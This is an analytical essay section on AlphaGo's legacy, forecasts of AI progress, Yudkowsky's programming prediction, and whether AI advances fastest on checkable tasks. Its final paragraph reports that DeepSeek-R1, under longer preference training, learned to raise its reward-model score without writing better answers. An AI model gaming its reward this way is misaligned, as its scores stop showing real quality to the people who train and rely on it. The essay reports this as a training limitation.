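I think Hanson was closer to the truth about what a general system has to contain, and Yudkowsky was closer about how the system would acquire it. The second question matters more for timelines. If programmers had needed to enter centuries of human knowledge piece by piece, as Lenat tried to do, that would have slowed AGI down a great deal. The need for that knowledge slowed AI much less once a network could learn it from the web in a few months.

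### How much credit does AlphaGo deserve?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that AlphaGo's win showed DeepMind's techniques were ready for real scientific problems. He called AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. He also linked the match to AlphaFold, the protein-structure program for which he shared a Nobel Prize, and to AlphaEvolve, which searches for better computer code.

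Dean accepts that AlphaProof built on AlphaGo's ideas but doubts that AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve did. She is right about AlphaFold's method. It learned from protein structures that scientists had measured in laboratories, and it did not play against itself or search a tree of moves. AlphaGo may still have helped by giving DeepMind the confidence and money to attempt the problem. In that case, AlphaFold would be evidence of what a well-funded laboratory can do, but not of how far the Go method generalizes.

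It is harder to judge whether AlphaEvolve counts as part of AlphaGo's legacy. It does search, as Hassabis wrote, because it proposes changes to a program and keeps those that score well. But Deep Blue also searched, and if any search counts, calling a system part of AlphaGo's legacy is not very informative.

In 2025, one year after AlphaProof's silver, an advanced version of DeepMind's general model, Gemini, reached gold-medal level at the olympiad. Hassabis described the approach as inspired by AlphaGo but didn't explain how. In a Lean community (2025) discussion, one participant understood that DeepMind had used Gemini directly, without Lean to check its work, and asked whether this meant AlphaProof's approach was lacking. Aristotle's gold-level result the same year suggests that it wasn't. Still, a general language model had caught up with the specialized systems descended from AlphaGo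 on the kind of task that suited them best.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thought the next advances in AI would come from agents that learn mainly by acting in the world. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argued that AI could handle a wider range of tasks after it turned from games to human data, but lost the ability to discover things for itself. They also expected useful human data to run short. They cited AlphaProof as an early example of learning from experience.

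If they are right, AlphaGo Zero was ahead of its time rather than a dead end. But Sutton's more recent views make it an awkward model for future AI. Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarizes his argument that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely inside a perfect simulator, and its network stopped changing when training ended.

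### Was programming the next sign?

In his January 2016 post, Yudkowsky guessed that the next sign after AlphaGo might be a similar sudden jump in machine programming, not to human level, but to things people had considered impossibly difficult for AI. He made this guess publicly, unlike his earlier choice of Go, so anyone can check it.

He picked the right field. By late 2026, AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. In 2016, hardly anyone would have considered programming an easy next step for a neural network.

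It is less clear that the improvement came as a jump. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, had a rating of 2,029 on the programming-contest site Codeforces, ahead of about 96% of human contestants. R1-Zero, an earlier stage of the same project, had a rating of 1,444, ahead of about 80%. That is a large gain in a short time, but two stages of one project can't show the earlier trend.

Epoch AI's index of benchmark results gives a rough idea of the trend. Over two years, the faster progress of reasoning models like R1, at 14 points a year instead of 6, has produced a lead of

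$$\frac{2 \times (14 - 6)}{6} \approx 2.7 \text{ years}$$

of progress at the slower rate, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The index covers many abilities besides programming, so it could hide a bigger jump there. On this evidence, though, progress sped up considerably without breaking away from its past as sharply as Go ratings did. Yudkowsky's guess was good about what AI would soon be able to do, and doubtful about how abruptly.

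### Did AI need few new ideas?

In mathematics and programming, the record since 2017 mostly supports MIRI's view that AI needed fewer breakthroughs than MIRI staff had once thought. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and the methods behind its progress appear to build on earlier ones. *DeepSeek-R1* used a simplified version of a learning algorithm from 2017, and AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's search with a language model.

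The biggest new idea was probably the transformer, the type of network behind language models, which Google researchers introduced two months after MIRI's statement. Vedder attributes progress since then mainly to training objectives, data and scale, and less to network design. He also traces the idea of predicting the next word to the 1940s. On this account, AI progressed from board games to conversation through one major invention and a great deal of computing power.

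Other people would count more breakthroughs. Training on human preferences and training on problems with checkable answers could each be considered a breakthrough or just the obvious next step. The claim that few breakthroughs remain is hard to refute unless someone defines "breakthrough" in advance.

MIRI could also have been right about the number of breakthroughs partly by luck, since the most important one had little to do with AlphaGo.

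We also don't know how many are left. Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, and thinks they lack a way to keep learning after training. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build one, so he has a reason to emphasize what they lack. If he meant a quarter of the distance to AGI, and AI covered that quarter in the eight years since the first GPT model, the rest would take another 24 years at the same pace. Even on this pessimistic reading, the wait would be much shorter than the centuries Hanson once estimated.

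### Does AI still do best where a computer can check the answer?

In 2017 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed the features of Go that made it convenient for AI. His list gave reason to expect AI to advance fastest where a computer can score each attempt quickly and reliably. Competitive programming fits this well, because a computer can check a program against test cases almost at once, and R1's contest rating improved a great deal.

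R1 did much worse at real software engineering, even though tests can check that too. It fixed 49.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of problems from real software projects. DeepSeek wrote that this was not a huge improvement on its previous model. Each attempt took so long to evaluate that the company had done little reinforcement learning on these tasks, but DeepSeek expected to fix this with more efficient training. Leading models have since solved most of the problems in that benchmark, so slow checking delayed progress in software engineering for only a year or two.

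Conversation doesn't fit the prediction, because language models learned to write good replies even though no program can verify that a reply is helpful or well written. They learned mostly by imitating people. DeepSeek then improved R1's replies with a second network trained to predict which of two answers a judge would prefer. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares R1's answers with a rival's, R1's score rose from 62.1% to 87.6% in the last stage of training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, still lists both learning from preferences and practice on checkable answers as standard ways to improve a language model.

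However, a preference score is easier to cheat than a proof checker. DeepSeek used preference scores for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because with more training the model learned to get higher scores from the scoring network without writing better answers. AlphaGo Zero could play 29 million games without this problem, since the only way to score well at Go is to win.
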